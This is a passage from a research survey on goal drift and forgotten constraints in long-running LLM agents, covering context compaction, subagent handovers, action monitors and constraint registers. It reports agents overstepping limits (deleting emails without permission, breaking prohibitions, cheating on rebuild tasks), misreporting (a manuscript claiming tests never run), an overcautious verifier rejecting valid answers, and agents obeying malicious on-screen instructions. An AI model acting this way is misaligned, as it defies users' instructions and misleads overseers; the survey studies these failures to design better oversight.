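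Realistic work can still produce drift in newer models. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing instruction and 12 consecutive requests, with comments in the code arguing against the instruction. GPT-5 mini, told to favour speed over repeated security checks, complied at first but was violating the instruction in every run by the ninth request. It didn't drift in this way when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The model stopped following a constraint rather than its objective, but the result shows that resistance to drift in the trading fund doesn't carry over to every setting.

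Some papers use "drift" for a different quantity. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports a mean drift rate of 42.5% for five newer agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 58.4% for an earlier group. Those rates measure how susceptible agents are to bad information when half the content they receive is contaminated.

### From a planted rival to a research request

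In the trading fund simulation, the pressure to drift comes from emails that argue for the wrong goal. An agent researching employee turnover can drift without such pressure, moving to job satisfaction because it finds more material on that topic or a number that is easier to get. A model that ignores persuasive emails may still choose the convenient metric, and the simulation can't show whether it will.

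The simulation also offers only two goals and makes the right purchase fairly obvious. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are unlikely to face such a binary choice or such persistent pressure. They advise against using their test to compare future frontier models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored too well for the test to be informative.

Goal switching more closely resembles research. Menon and colleagues give the example of a literature review, which is a temporary goal on the way to finishing a project. After sixty searches for studies, an agent has to stop collecting and answer the question, with a context full of examples of itself collecting. The experiments on inherited records are also relevant, since research systems pass notes between subagents and a writing agent may continue from a history that another model produced. These experiments give reason to look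 for drift at such handovers, but they don't estimate how often research agents drift.

### Commitment drift and binding drift

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) argues that a single drift score mixes at least two failures. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts. In binding drift, the intention is still there, but the agent no longer connects it to the right object. Suppose an agent researching the four-day week plans to take the turnover figure from the British trial. It shows commitment drift if its later notes no longer mention turnover, and binding drift if the notes still contain the plan but it takes the figure from a Spanish trial. The first failure requires storing the plan outside the model, and the second requires placing the goal and its object together in the prompt.

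Arjmandi, an independent researcher, built an agent to separate the two in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. Three components run on a language model: one interprets changes in the game, one submits goals, hypotheses and proposed experiments, and one chooses actions. Only a conventional program, the Executive, can change the agent's knowledge record, and it accepts a rule as tested only when a prediction logged before an action matches the result.

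Two switches control the repairs. One turns off the commitment store, a plan that the acting component consults at each step. The other turns off the join, which shows each active goal next to the object it concerns, in the same place in the prompt every turn. Neither switch changes the rest of the system.

When the store is switched off, the agent has no plan to depart from. In every run, the Executive therefore compiles the plan that the full system would have followed, hides it from the agent, and compares each action with this shadow plan. An action is aligned if it carries out the planned step, a binding error if it is the planned action on the wrong object, and abandonment if it matches neither the planned action nor the planned target.

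The instrument also excludes a run as faulty if the Executive refuses more than a quarter of any component's proposals, if the prompt exceeds a size limit, or if the model too rarely repeats test markers hidden in the prompt. Four of the first eight runs failed these checks. The main experiment used one game, with three runs for each setting that produced scores.

| Commitment store | Join | Binding error | Abandonment |
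|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| On | Off | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Off | On | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Off | Off | Undefined | Undefined |

Without the store, the agent departed from the shadow plan at almost every step. One of the three runs produced no plan to compare, so the 1.00 is based on the other two. With both repairs turned off, the agent formed no hypotheses linking actions to effects in any of four attempts, so the Executive had nothing to compile into a plan.

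The result is weaker than the jump from 0 to 1 suggests. With the store off, the agent couldn't see the plan that the Executive scored it against, so some departure from the plan was inevitable. The join was still on and displayed the active goals every turn. The agent had therefore lost access to its plan, but the score doesn't show that it had lost its objective. There is also no sign that the plan was worth following, because no version of the system completed a level in 52 runs.

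Binding drift never appeared, even in a second game where the agent had to aim at particular objects. Arjmandi explains that the Executive handles aiming in code and so prevents the error whether or not the join is on. His experiment therefore can't show that the join fixes binding drift.

The distinction is still useful when reading a trajectory. If the objective is missing from a summary or a subagent's instructions, the system failed to pass it on. Repeating the objective more often won't help if it was there but the agent attached it to the wrong study.

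### Checking each action against the request

A checker can compare each proposed search or experiment with the user's request before the agent carries it out, even though a research run has no shadow plan. The checker needs the proposed action, a short history of the run and the user's request in its original wording, since the agent's plan may already have drifted from that request.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents such a checker, DeAction, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A quick check passes obviously relevant actions, and a slower analysis examines the rest and predicts their consequences. If DeAction flags an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent proposes a different action. The researchers tested it on 2,264 steps, of which human annotators had marked 1,000 as misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the underlying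 model, it caught 76.8% of the misaligned steps, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Two earlier methods on the same model caught slightly fewer, and only 56% to 61% of their alarms were correct.

These figures imply that DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable steps. In ordinary research, where off-task steps are probably rarer, a larger share of its alarms would be false. If five of an agent's 100 actions were off-task, the same rates would produce about four correct alarms and six or seven false ones. More than half of the misaligned steps in the test also came from agents obeying malicious instructions on the screen, which may be easier to recognise than a gradual drift away from turnover.

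Evidence from search tasks is more encouraging, though it measures whether answers improved, not whether alarms were correct. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervising model to agents that answer questions by searching. The supervisor makes a quick yes-or-no judgement at each step and only sometimes stops to reason and redirect the agent. Without special training, it improved single agents by an average of 1.84 points across seven benchmarks but made a system of five cooperating agents worse. After training, it improved single agents by 6.66 points and the five-agent system by 5.34. The trained supervisor intervened less than once per task in the single-agent test, and intervening as often as possible raised the single-agent gain to 17.11 points.

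The supervisor doesn't learn to recognise drift as such. Its training measures how much an intervention at state *s* would change the outcome:

*q*(*s*) = (1/*G*) Σ |*R*ⱼ − *b*|

*R*ⱼ is the average result after the *j*th of *G* trial interventions, and *b* is the average result without one. Because of the absolute value, a state where interventions ruin a good run ranks as high as one where they rescue a bad run. A separate part of the training teaches the supervisor which interventions help. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a second model suggesting useful interventions, whether or not the agent had drifted.

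Checking actions one at a time can miss drift in which every step looks reasonable. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up small deviations. In one example, an agent kept performing plausible confirmation steps after it had set a computer's volume. The total deviation triggered the alarm, though no single step was large enough to do so. A research monitor could likewise track how many recent searches concern turnover, instead of checking only whether the latest one could be relevant.

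An agent's searches may give early warning of drift. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a manager pressing an agent to email more clients than its instructions allowed. The agent searched for ineligible contacts in all fifteen runs, but emailed any in only two (according to the abstract) or four (according to the results table). Someone checking only the emails would have missed most of this behaviour. But flagging every widened search would also have flagged many runs in which the agent went on to behave correctly.

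The other difficulty is cost, since a language model has to read something at every step. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) avoids much of this cost by converting a programming agent's run into a graph of actions and applying fixed rules to it. The paper argues that using a model as a judge adds instability, and that a reviewer with tools is expensive. Fixed rules give the same verdict every time they are applied to the same run. They could catch a research agent repeating itself, but probably not one that works methodically on the wrong subject.

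### Tracing the objective to the metric and the decision

Rasheed and colleagues want the record of a run to link the objective to both the metric and the decision to accept the result. An auditor can then ask whether the metric measures what the user wanted, and whether its value justifies the decision.

For the four-day week, the objective is to find its effect on turnover compared with firms that kept five days. A suitable metric is the difference in annual leaving rates between the two groups. The agent might decide in advance to report a reduction only if most of the controlled studies find one. If an auditor finds satisfaction scores in place of leaving rates, the metric does not match the objective. If the agent has the right leaving rates but reports success when they are equal, its decision does not follow from the metric. The AI Scientist's claim to have saved energy rested mainly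 on better accuracy, so it would have failed one of these two checks.

The agent has to write down its metric and its rule for accepting a result before it sees the results, so that it can't choose either to suit them. Arjmandi's Executive enforces a similar order by accepting only predictions that the agent logged before acting. The metric and the rule take little effort to write down, but a person may need to know the field to judge them, for example to see that intention to quit is a poor substitute for quitting.

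This check works best when an experiment produces a number. It is harder to apply to a report based on several kinds of evidence, where the answer doesn't depend on a single metric. It also misses omissions, because an agent can choose the right metric and apply it correctly to only the three studies it happened to find. Rasheed and colleagues argue for the method but don't test it, so its error rate is unknown.

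### A reviewer who hasn't seen the run

A reviewer can draw a conclusion from only the user's exact request and the raw results (the source passages or the experiment's output) before seeing the agent's plan, notes or draft. A large difference between that conclusion and the report's is a reason to look for drift.

The trading experiments give indirect support for withholding the agent's history from a reviewer. When Arike and colleagues emptied agents' contexts after the temporary phase but left the portfolios and system prompts in place, drift no longer grew with the length of that phase. Menon and colleagues found that a record of drifted behavior could mislead models that otherwise kept to the goal. A reviewer who reads the whole trajectory might be misled in the same way, but neither experiment tested reviewers. Even without the history, a reviewer that runs on the same model as the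 agent may choose the same convenient metric.

This method can be expensive. A heavy run of Google's research agent takes in up to 900,000 tokens, and a reviewer who reads only part of that material depends on whoever chose it. The reviewer also can't assess evidence the agent never collected. If the agent collected forty satisfaction surveys, the reviewer can tell that the question about turnover is still open, but not whether turnover studies exist. The reviewer also can't tell when the work changed direction, because that requires examining the agent's trajectory. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) does this by checking research agents' actions, claims and sub-queries separately.

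A correct objection may not be enough to fix an agent's work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) analysed the logs of agents that attempted machine-learning papers and received criticism from AI reviewers. The agents often failed to judge which criticism to act on and struggled to repair the research design when the reviews were negative.

### When an agent should leave its plan

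The same agents had trouble abandoning failing approaches. A monitor that treats every departure from the plan as drift would make this worse by pushing them back to those approaches. Changing direction matters especially on hard search questions like those in BrowseComp. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed runs on that benchmark to the choice of search direction, compared with around 6% on GAIA, another benchmark for AI assistants.

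Different paths can also lead to the same answer. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which repeated runs on financial tasks agreed on 67% to 69% of their tool paths but on 94% to 95% of their decisions. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs and found that both followed the usual path about equally closely at the halfway point, with a significant difference appearing only at 75%. The paper recommends correcting agents in mid-run, but on these figures a monitor that measures distance from the usual path would have little evidence to act on before the 75% point.

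Ning and colleagues' definition handles this better because it counts an action as aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal, even if it is inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful. Suppose an agent plans to get turnover figures from company reports, finds that the reports don't publish them, and turns to government labour statistics. It has changed its plan but is still pursuing its objective. If it turns to satisfaction surveys because they are easier to find, it has abandoned the objective too. To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs the original request and the agent's reason for the change. It should check that reason against the search results, because an agent that has drifted may also give a plausible one.

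The response to an alarm should depend on how reliable the alarm is. If the alarm is false, asking the agent to explain how its next search serves the request adds one step, but blocking the search or rejecting the result can make the whole run fail. Shen and colleagues describe a verifier that kept rejecting answers that already met the user's request, so the other agents kept revising them. They count this as goal drift too, because the verifier put its own goal of accepting only answers beyond doubt ahead of finishing the task.

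## Why constraints given at the start stop being applied

An agent can pursue the right objective and still stop following the conditions that came with it. For example, the agent researching the four-day week might use only studies from 2020 or later for thirty searches, as instructed, and then cite one from 2017. By then the date limit may be so far back in the context that it no longer affects the agent. A summary may have omitted it, or the coordinating agent may have left it out of a subagent's instructions. If a script was filtering studies by year, the agent may have deleted the filter while fixing something else. The report may even state that every study dates from 2020 or later, because the agent writing it copied that claim from the plan.

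Alternatively, the agent may have had the limit in its context and cited the 2017 study anyway because it was short of evidence. The finished report would look the same, but the developer would need a different fix.

### When the constraint is far back in the context

According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, models use information near either end of a long context more reliably than information in between. Rasheed and colleagues cite this "lost in the middle" effect to explain why agents lose early requirements, but it better explains why they lose constraints that the user adds halfway through a run. The user's original request comes at or near the beginning of the context, so the effect should, if anything, help agents retain it.

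Length may still weaken a constraint in other ways. *Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) cites a study by Gamage (2026) in which prohibitions lost their effect as a conversation grew. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text. Shiyang Chen's own check found no violations when a rule was visible in a 5,900-token context, but a research run is far longer than that.

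Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." It deleted nothing in 100 sessions while its context grew to 100,000 tokens. This was a mild test, because the scripted message urging the agent to continue came only after the context had reached that length.

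### When a summary omits it

Compaction is the best-supported explanation. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 prompts that agent systems use to request summaries and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. A date limit is neither, so a summary can leave it out. After finishing the British trials, an agent needs to know that the French ones come next, but it can keep searching without knowing the date limit.

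In the email experiment, Wang and colleagues compacted the context at 100,000 tokens and then sent a message such as "continue". The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions and lost it in the other 75. The agent deleted emails without permission in two of the 25 (8%) and 28 of the 75 (37%), or 30 sessions in total. The sessions aren't all independent, since they came from 20 random seeds, each run with five versions of the final message.

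The researchers also measured how often constraints survive compaction. They wrote 15 constraints, inserted each into 50 long records in each of three settings, and had various programs and models compact the records. Another model then judged whether the constraint was still there. One setting used web research runs from OpenResearcher, where a single request precedes a long series of searches. On average, only 5.4% of the constraints survived in those runs. The paper's headline figure of 17% must cover a different set of compaction methods, because the averages for the other two settings in the same table, 11.6% and 1.1%, are also below 17%.

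Constraints get lost partly because summaries grow little as the input gets longer. When the input increased from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the compacted text stayed about the same length, so it had to cover ten times as much material. In the setting where agents used tools, the best retention was about 90% for the shortest inputs and fell steadily as inputs grew. Telling the model that a constraint was important helped somewhat, raising retention from 24% to 38% with the best open summariser in that setting.

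Constraints inserted into an agent's record may be unusually easy to lose, because the agent never worked under them. Wang and colleagues therefore tested 126 constraints that had been in coding requests from the start. No method kept more than 28.6% of these, though most kept a larger share than they had of the inserted ones. Some agents had repeated the constraint while working, which gave the summariser a more recent copy.

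Stronger models keep more of the constraints they are given. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex, on tasks that included replicating machine-learning papers. In another task, agents had to rebuild a program but were not allowed to copy it, use the internet or derive their version from the original. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a rule cannot be recovered once a summary omits it.

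Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Some of the rise over a run may therefore reflect which models were still compacting late in the run.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. Summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall, but dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions to leave something alone. The researchers suggest that an agent can recover requirements about what to build from its own files. In research, an agent could likewise tell from a heading in its draft that the user asked for a section on small firms, but it couldn't tell from a list of twelve recent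 studies that the user had ruled out older ones.

| Setting | Study | Constraints kept in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Web research, inserted constraints | Wang and colleagues | 5.4% on average |
| Coding, original constraints | Wang and colleagues | 28.6% at best |
| Rebuilding a program, three rules | Salle and colleagues | About 69% in the first summary |
| Real coding sessions | Salle and colleagues | 81% |
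| Office tasks, 300-word summaries | Shiyang Chen | 88% |
| Office tasks, 15-word summaries | Shiyang Chen | 23% |

The rates vary too widely for any one of them to describe compaction in general. The only row about web research has the lowest rate, but it combines inserted constraints with mostly open models. These experiments don't include a commercial research agent, which could do much better.

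Shiyang Chen provides the strongest evidence that agents break rules because the rules drop out of their context. In his tests, agents running on seven models did office tasks under rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. They never broke a rule while it was visible, but did so 30% of the time after compaction summarized their context. On five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these cases involved an attacker trying to get the rule removed. Agents that were never given the rule took the prohibited action 47% of the time, so losing a rule had nearly the same effect as never stating it.

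He also edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. The model violated the rule in 60% of runs when he removed the rule from the summary and in none when he put it back. The samples are small and he deliberately made the compaction harsh, but the only difference between these runs was whether the summary included the rule.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from such studies that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes the loss. It notes that replacing old tool results with placeholders let agents solve as many coding tasks as summarising did. But an agent can solve a task without keeping every constraint, and Salle and colleagues note that both methods in that comparison left the original prompt in place. Wang and colleagues tested two methods that shorten the context without rewriting it. One kept only the last five turns, and the other deleted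 words that a small classifier judged dispensable. Both lost practically every constraint inserted at the start of the record. Whether constraints survive seems to depend on whether the user's own message stays in the context.

### When another agent takes over part of the work

A subagent can't apply the date limit if it never receives it. The experiments on compaction don't measure how often this happens, and Salle and colleagues leave subagents to future work.

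Shiyang Chen had some models continue from summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 violated the rules in 7% of runs when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. The evidence is indirect for subagents, but a coordinator's instructions to a subagent also replace a longer history with a short text. A careful subagent therefore probably can't make up for careless instructions.

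In another of his tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, but didn't increase them when the same rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved. People using a research agent normally type their constraints into a user message.

### When the agent revises its own files

Agents often keep plans, notes and code in files, which survive compaction. But an agent can make unintended changes when it rewrites a file. After several revisions, "studies published since 2020" in a plan might become "recent studies", and even an agent that rereads the plan would then apply the wrong limit.

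Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this kind of decay. The Microsoft researchers built DELEGATE-52, a benchmark with 310 sets of documents from 52 professional fields. Each editing task has a reverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merges the files back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers chained ten such round trips, for 20 edits in all, and scored the document after *k* edits:

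RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ/₂)

Here *s* is the original, *ŝ*ₖ/₂ is the version after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Each field has its own way of calculating similarity. For recipes, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score substantially, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't.

All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%, and the average across all models was about 50%. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but ended at 48% and 64%. Giving four of the models tools for reading, writing and running code lowered their scores by six points on average, though the researchers used only a basic harness.

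The model made each edit in a new session, with the complete document and the instruction in its context, so the damage came from the editing and not from forgetting earlier parts of a conversation. The 25% loss is a drop in a similarity score, not the probability that a constraint in a plan will disappear. The edits also restructured whole documents, and an agent that corrects one line of its plan should do less damage.

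The benchmark also gives little evidence that constraints are lost when agents revise code. Python was the only field in which most models were reliable, with 17 of the 19 preserving the files almost perfectly. An agent is more likely to garble a constraint in its written plan than in a Python script, at least when it has no reason to change that part of the script. An agent trying to make a failing experiment run may remove the constraint on purpose.

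### When the report describes the plan and not the run

The AI Scientist planned to test cross-validation at *k* = 2, 3, 4 and 5 but ran it only at 2. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the manuscript still described the broader evaluation.

They blame the limited context window, and their diagram shows the requirement outside it by step 15. The sizes of the code revisions make that doubtful, and so does the size of the window. The script had about 7,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, while GPT-4o has a 128,000-token window. Error messages and earlier attempts would have added more, but probably not enough to fill it.

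The mismatch between the manuscript and the code doesn't depend on when the values went missing. A writer that receives both a plan and results can take its description of the method from the plan, which is already written in complete sentences. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* points out that compaction can make this more likely, because a summary may contain a plan that the summarising model wrote itself, and the agent that continues from it can't distinguish that plan from established fact. A plan to test four values can then become a claim that four values were tested, without any further experiment.

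This last error hides the earlier one. Readers could object that the test was too narrow if the methods section listed a single value of *k*, but they have no reason to check when it lists four.

### Two research projects over six days

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, examined how agents followed instructions in much longer runs with a newer model. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 in API credit and additional credit for graphics processors.

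The agents did the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1, both clear rejections.

The logs also showed what the researchers call instruction drift. The agents acknowledged some of the rules early on and later ignored them.

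| Instruction | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Keep the paper to nine pages | Both papers ran onto a tenth |
| Keep the abstract within a limit | Both abstracts exceeded it |
| Explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent approves an earlier start | One agent settled on a method after five hours; the other committed to its main finding 40 hours early |
| Use the one paid review from refine.ink, an AI reviewing service | Only one of the two agents used it |

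The conference would have rejected either paper for its length alone, before review. An agent can check a page limit at any time by looking at the PDF, so an unclear rule can't explain the overrun.

The cause is less certain. Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction, but they didn't compare the summaries with the instructions or test the effect of repeating a rule. A software fault also forced them to reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each reset removed some of the agent's context. They doubt the resets mattered much, because the two papers were similarly poor despite the different number of resets. That argument is more about the quality of the research than about whether the agents followed particular rules.

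Some of the lapses may have causes other than memory. The papers could have run past nine pages because the agents added caveats in response to criticism from AI reviewers, or because the researchers asked for a more readable rewrite at the end. Stopping exploration before 48 hours wasn't necessarily a violation, since a subagent could approve an early end.

The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving almost 100 hours unused, and produced a paper with badly formatted figures and no appendices. Many of the earlier research failures recurred. The new harness kept nearly all the instructions in one file that the agent read on every turn, so forgetting would have been an unlikely explanation for a broken rule. But the account of this run doesn't mention the page limit or the paid review,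 so it doesn't show whether forgetting was the cause.

The study has five runs, including two pilots, on two questions from one field. It can show that a capable agent sometimes ignores plain instructions in runs lasting several days, but not how often. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. That matters less here because anyone can check a paper's length.

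### Forgetting and overriding

An agent forgets a constraint when the constraint is missing from its context or the model fails to take it into account. It overrides a constraint when it has the constraint available but gives something else priority. One way to tell the two apart is to restate the constraint just before the step where the agent breaks it. If the agent then complies, forgetting was the more likely cause.

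In their email experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the user's first message after compaction, which reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Forgetting therefore explains many of the violations but not all, because in the remaining 13 sessions the agent deleted emails even though the rule was in the user's latest message. Some summaries had changed the job to deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent may have followed that instruction instead.

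Their multiple-choice test on research runs, which put the agent under no such pressure, gave a different result. After compaction, the model chose the answer that respected the constraint 53.7% of the time, little better than a coin toss. When the constraint was restated immediately before the question, that rose to 96%, so forgetting accounted for nearly all the failures in this test.

When Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild programs, however, cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. The researchers add that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to include it in its next summary. The violation could then explain why the rule is missing, and someone reading only the summaries would get the order wrong.

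Pressure to perform can lead agents to override constraints at high rates. Rasheed and colleagues cite a benchmark by Li and colleagues in which agents could achieve good results on a target while breaking a mandatory constraint. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4% across 12 models, and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview had the highest. The benchmark mainly concerns agents that put the target first. It doesn't show that they had lost the constraint, although Rasheed and colleagues use it to illustrate constraints lapsing during execution. A research agent faces similar pressure when its user wants a firm conclusion but only three studies meet the date limit.

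To prevent forgetting, a harness can keep the user's exact constraints outside the text it summarises and include them in every subagent's instructions. In Shiyang Chen's main experiment, restoring the rule after each compaction brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens. These measures won't reliably prevent violations when an agent already has the rule but produces a reason to ignore it.

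Enforcing a limit in software keeps the agent from overriding it. For example, a search tool could refuse to return pages from before 2020, much as OpenAI turned its list of permitted websites into a setting. That would also work if the agent had forgotten the limit. But software can't easily enforce a rule such as "use only studies with a proper comparison group", because someone has to judge what counts as proper. For rules like this, it helps to reduce the pressure to override them, for instance by telling the agent that "only three studies qualify, and they disagree" is an acceptable answer.

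### Whether larger context windows solve the problem

A larger context window has the advantage of postponing compaction, and a run that is never compacted can't lose a rule in a summary. Two of the models that Salle and colleagues tested at different compaction thresholds have windows of about a million tokens. The researchers forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens because it would rarely have happened otherwise on their tasks. At 380,000, those two models and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted only 0.7 to 2 times per run. Many web research runs would fit into a million tokens without compaction.

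Longer projects still fill the window, and the summary then has to omit more. Wang and colleagues found that retention fell as the input grew, at least up to 100,000 tokens. A harness with a larger window therefore compacts less often but may lose more each time. They measured only single compactions, so their results don't show which effect is larger over a whole run. The full advertised window may not be usable either. When they tried to test GPT-5.4-mini with 320,000 tokens, below its stated limit of 400,000, OpenAI's service kept returning errors.

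A larger context window also can't help with a constraint that never enters it. A coordinator with a very large window can still leave the date limit out of a subagent's brief. Editing errors would remain too. Documents in DELEGATE-52 degraded even though each edit involved only about 15,000 tokens, a small fraction of what the best models tested could read.

A larger context window also does not stop an agent from overriding a rule. The agents that cheated before their first compaction still had the rules in their context, and a larger window would not have removed the temptation to break those rules.

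## Detecting constraints that have lapsed

An agent can break a constraint that is still in its context, so a harness needs to detect breaches as well as prevent forgetting. One method is a constraint register, a list of the user's conditions that the harness keeps outside the context window, with a test for each condition where possible. Rasheed and colleagues propose a version called a persistent constraint graph, which would store requirements such as *k* ∈ {2, 3, 4, 5} so that software could check the code and results against them. They don't test the graph, but other researchers have built and tested simpler systems.

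### Writing the register

The first step is to extract the constraints from the request. In Wang and colleagues' system, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message. It also receives the agent's previous reply, to interpret phrases like "do that from now on", and the current list of constraints, to avoid adding duplicates. It writes each constraint as one sentence and quotes the words that support it. The harness stores the list separately from the conversation and adds it to the end of every compacted summary. Shiyang Chen calls a similar measure Constraint Pinning.

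On web research runs, the register raised the share of constraints available after compaction from 5.4% to 95.1%. Compliance on the multiple-choice test rose from 53.7% to 96.3%, about the same as when the researchers restated the constraint by hand. Extraction took 0.03 seconds because a research run has one user message. It took up to 13 seconds for chats with hundreds of messages. In the chats, telling the summarising model to preserve constraints raised retention to 37.6% at best, compared with 90.3% for the register.

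A good summary prompt can make the register less necessary. Without a register, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in longer research runs with one summary prompt, but only 26% with another.

Real research requests may also be harder for the extractor than these tests. It is prompted to keep only instructions that would still apply if the user later asked about something unrelated, to skip instructions for the current task, and to discard uncertain cases. The inserted constraints were easy to recognize because they started with "For the rest of this session". A date limit in a research request has no such label and usually applies only to the current task, so the extractor could follow its instructions and still leave it out. A research register should instead include any condition that applies to more than one step.

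If the extractor misses a constraint, the harness never tests it, and a report that passes every test may still break that constraint. Even with the helpful label, the extractor missed 8% of the constraints on the agent's actions in research runs. To reduce this risk, the harness can show the user the register alongside the plan and keep the original request in the context. The extractor can also record a constraint wrongly. If it turned "begin with the official statistics" into a permanent rule, the agent might reject every other source. Wang and colleagues measured how many constraints the extractor caught, but not how often it added one that the user hadn't set.

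The agent shouldn't be able to edit the register, since it could delete *k* = 4 when that experiment crashes. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates the progress an agent claims from an official record that only the controlling program can change.

### Turning constraints into tests

StateGate uses four questions to decide whether code can take over a constraint from the prompt:

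- Can a program decide whether the agent has met it?
- Does the work leave evidence in files?
- Does the constraint apply beyond a single stage of the work?
- Would the code preserve the full meaning if the sentence disappeared from the prompt?

If any answer is no, the constraint stays in the prompt. The last question matters because StateGate also aims to shorten prompts. A research harness can run a test and still keep the constraint in the prompt.

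Suppose a user asks, "Is cross-validation with few folds reliable enough for recommender systems? Use papers from 2020 to 2025, only from the ACM and IEEE libraries. Test *k* = 2, 3, 4 and 5 on our data. Write at most 1,500 words, and prefer independent studies."

| Constraint | Test | When it runs | What the final report could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | Code compares publication dates | When the agent opens or cites a paper | An older paper shaped the plan but isn't cited |
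| ACM and IEEE only | Code compares web addresses with a list | Before a page loads | The agent copied a blog's account of an ACM paper and cited the paper |
| *k* in {2, 3, 4, 5} | Code looks for complete results for each value | After the experiments and before delivery | Only *k* = 2 ran |
| 1,500 words | Code counts words | Before delivery | Nothing |
| Prefer independent studies | An LLM judge compares the chosen studies with the rejected ones | After the agent selects its sources | The agent found independent studies and left them out |

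Even tests written in code require decisions. A paper can appear online in 2019 and in a journal in 2020, so the register must specify which date counts. For *k*, the program can count scores instead of files, because a crashed run may leave a file behind. *k*-fold cross-validation produces one score per fold, so the program can look for two, three, four and five scores, for a total of 14.

A faulty test may pass everything. StateGate's software guards against this by damaging simulated results and checking that the relevant test fails. In the example, a developer could delete the scores for *k* = 4 and see whether the program detects that they are missing.

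The judge needs a definition of "independent", which could mean that a study's authors didn't invent the method or that the method's developer didn't fund them. It also needs the search log, because the final report doesn't show which studies the agent rejected.

### Running the tests and responding to failures

Checking constraints at each tool call can stop a breach before it affects the work. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an audit layer that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that break a safety constraint set earlier. In the example, such a check would stop the browser from loading a blog.

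After compaction, the harness checks that the new summary doesn't contradict the register, for instance by changing "2020 to 2025" to "recent". Before delivery, it reruns every test on the report, the sources and the experimental output. A page count at this point would have caught the overlong papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

When a test fails, StateGate gives the agent a list of what is missing and makes it repeat the stage. It stops the run after a fixed number of failed attempts. *RunAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model checks constraints after each step. This system also explains the violation to the agent and retries, but if the retries fail, a language model carries out the step directly so that the run can continue. Continuing after failed checks may be acceptable when the constraint is a stylistic preference, but a research agent that continues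 after testing only *k* = 2 should at least disclose the gap in its report.

Huang and colleagues argue that tests in code keep working however long the context becomes. They express the compliance rate as:

*φ* = (1 − *δ*)^*m*

Here *m* is the number of required steps that code checks and *δ* is the probability that a single check goes wrong. The formula doesn't depend on context length. If each of the example's four code tests went wrong 2% of the time, the rate would be 0.98⁴, or about 92%. For constraints that remain in the prompt, the researchers multiply this by the probability that the model follows them, which they assume falls as the context grows.

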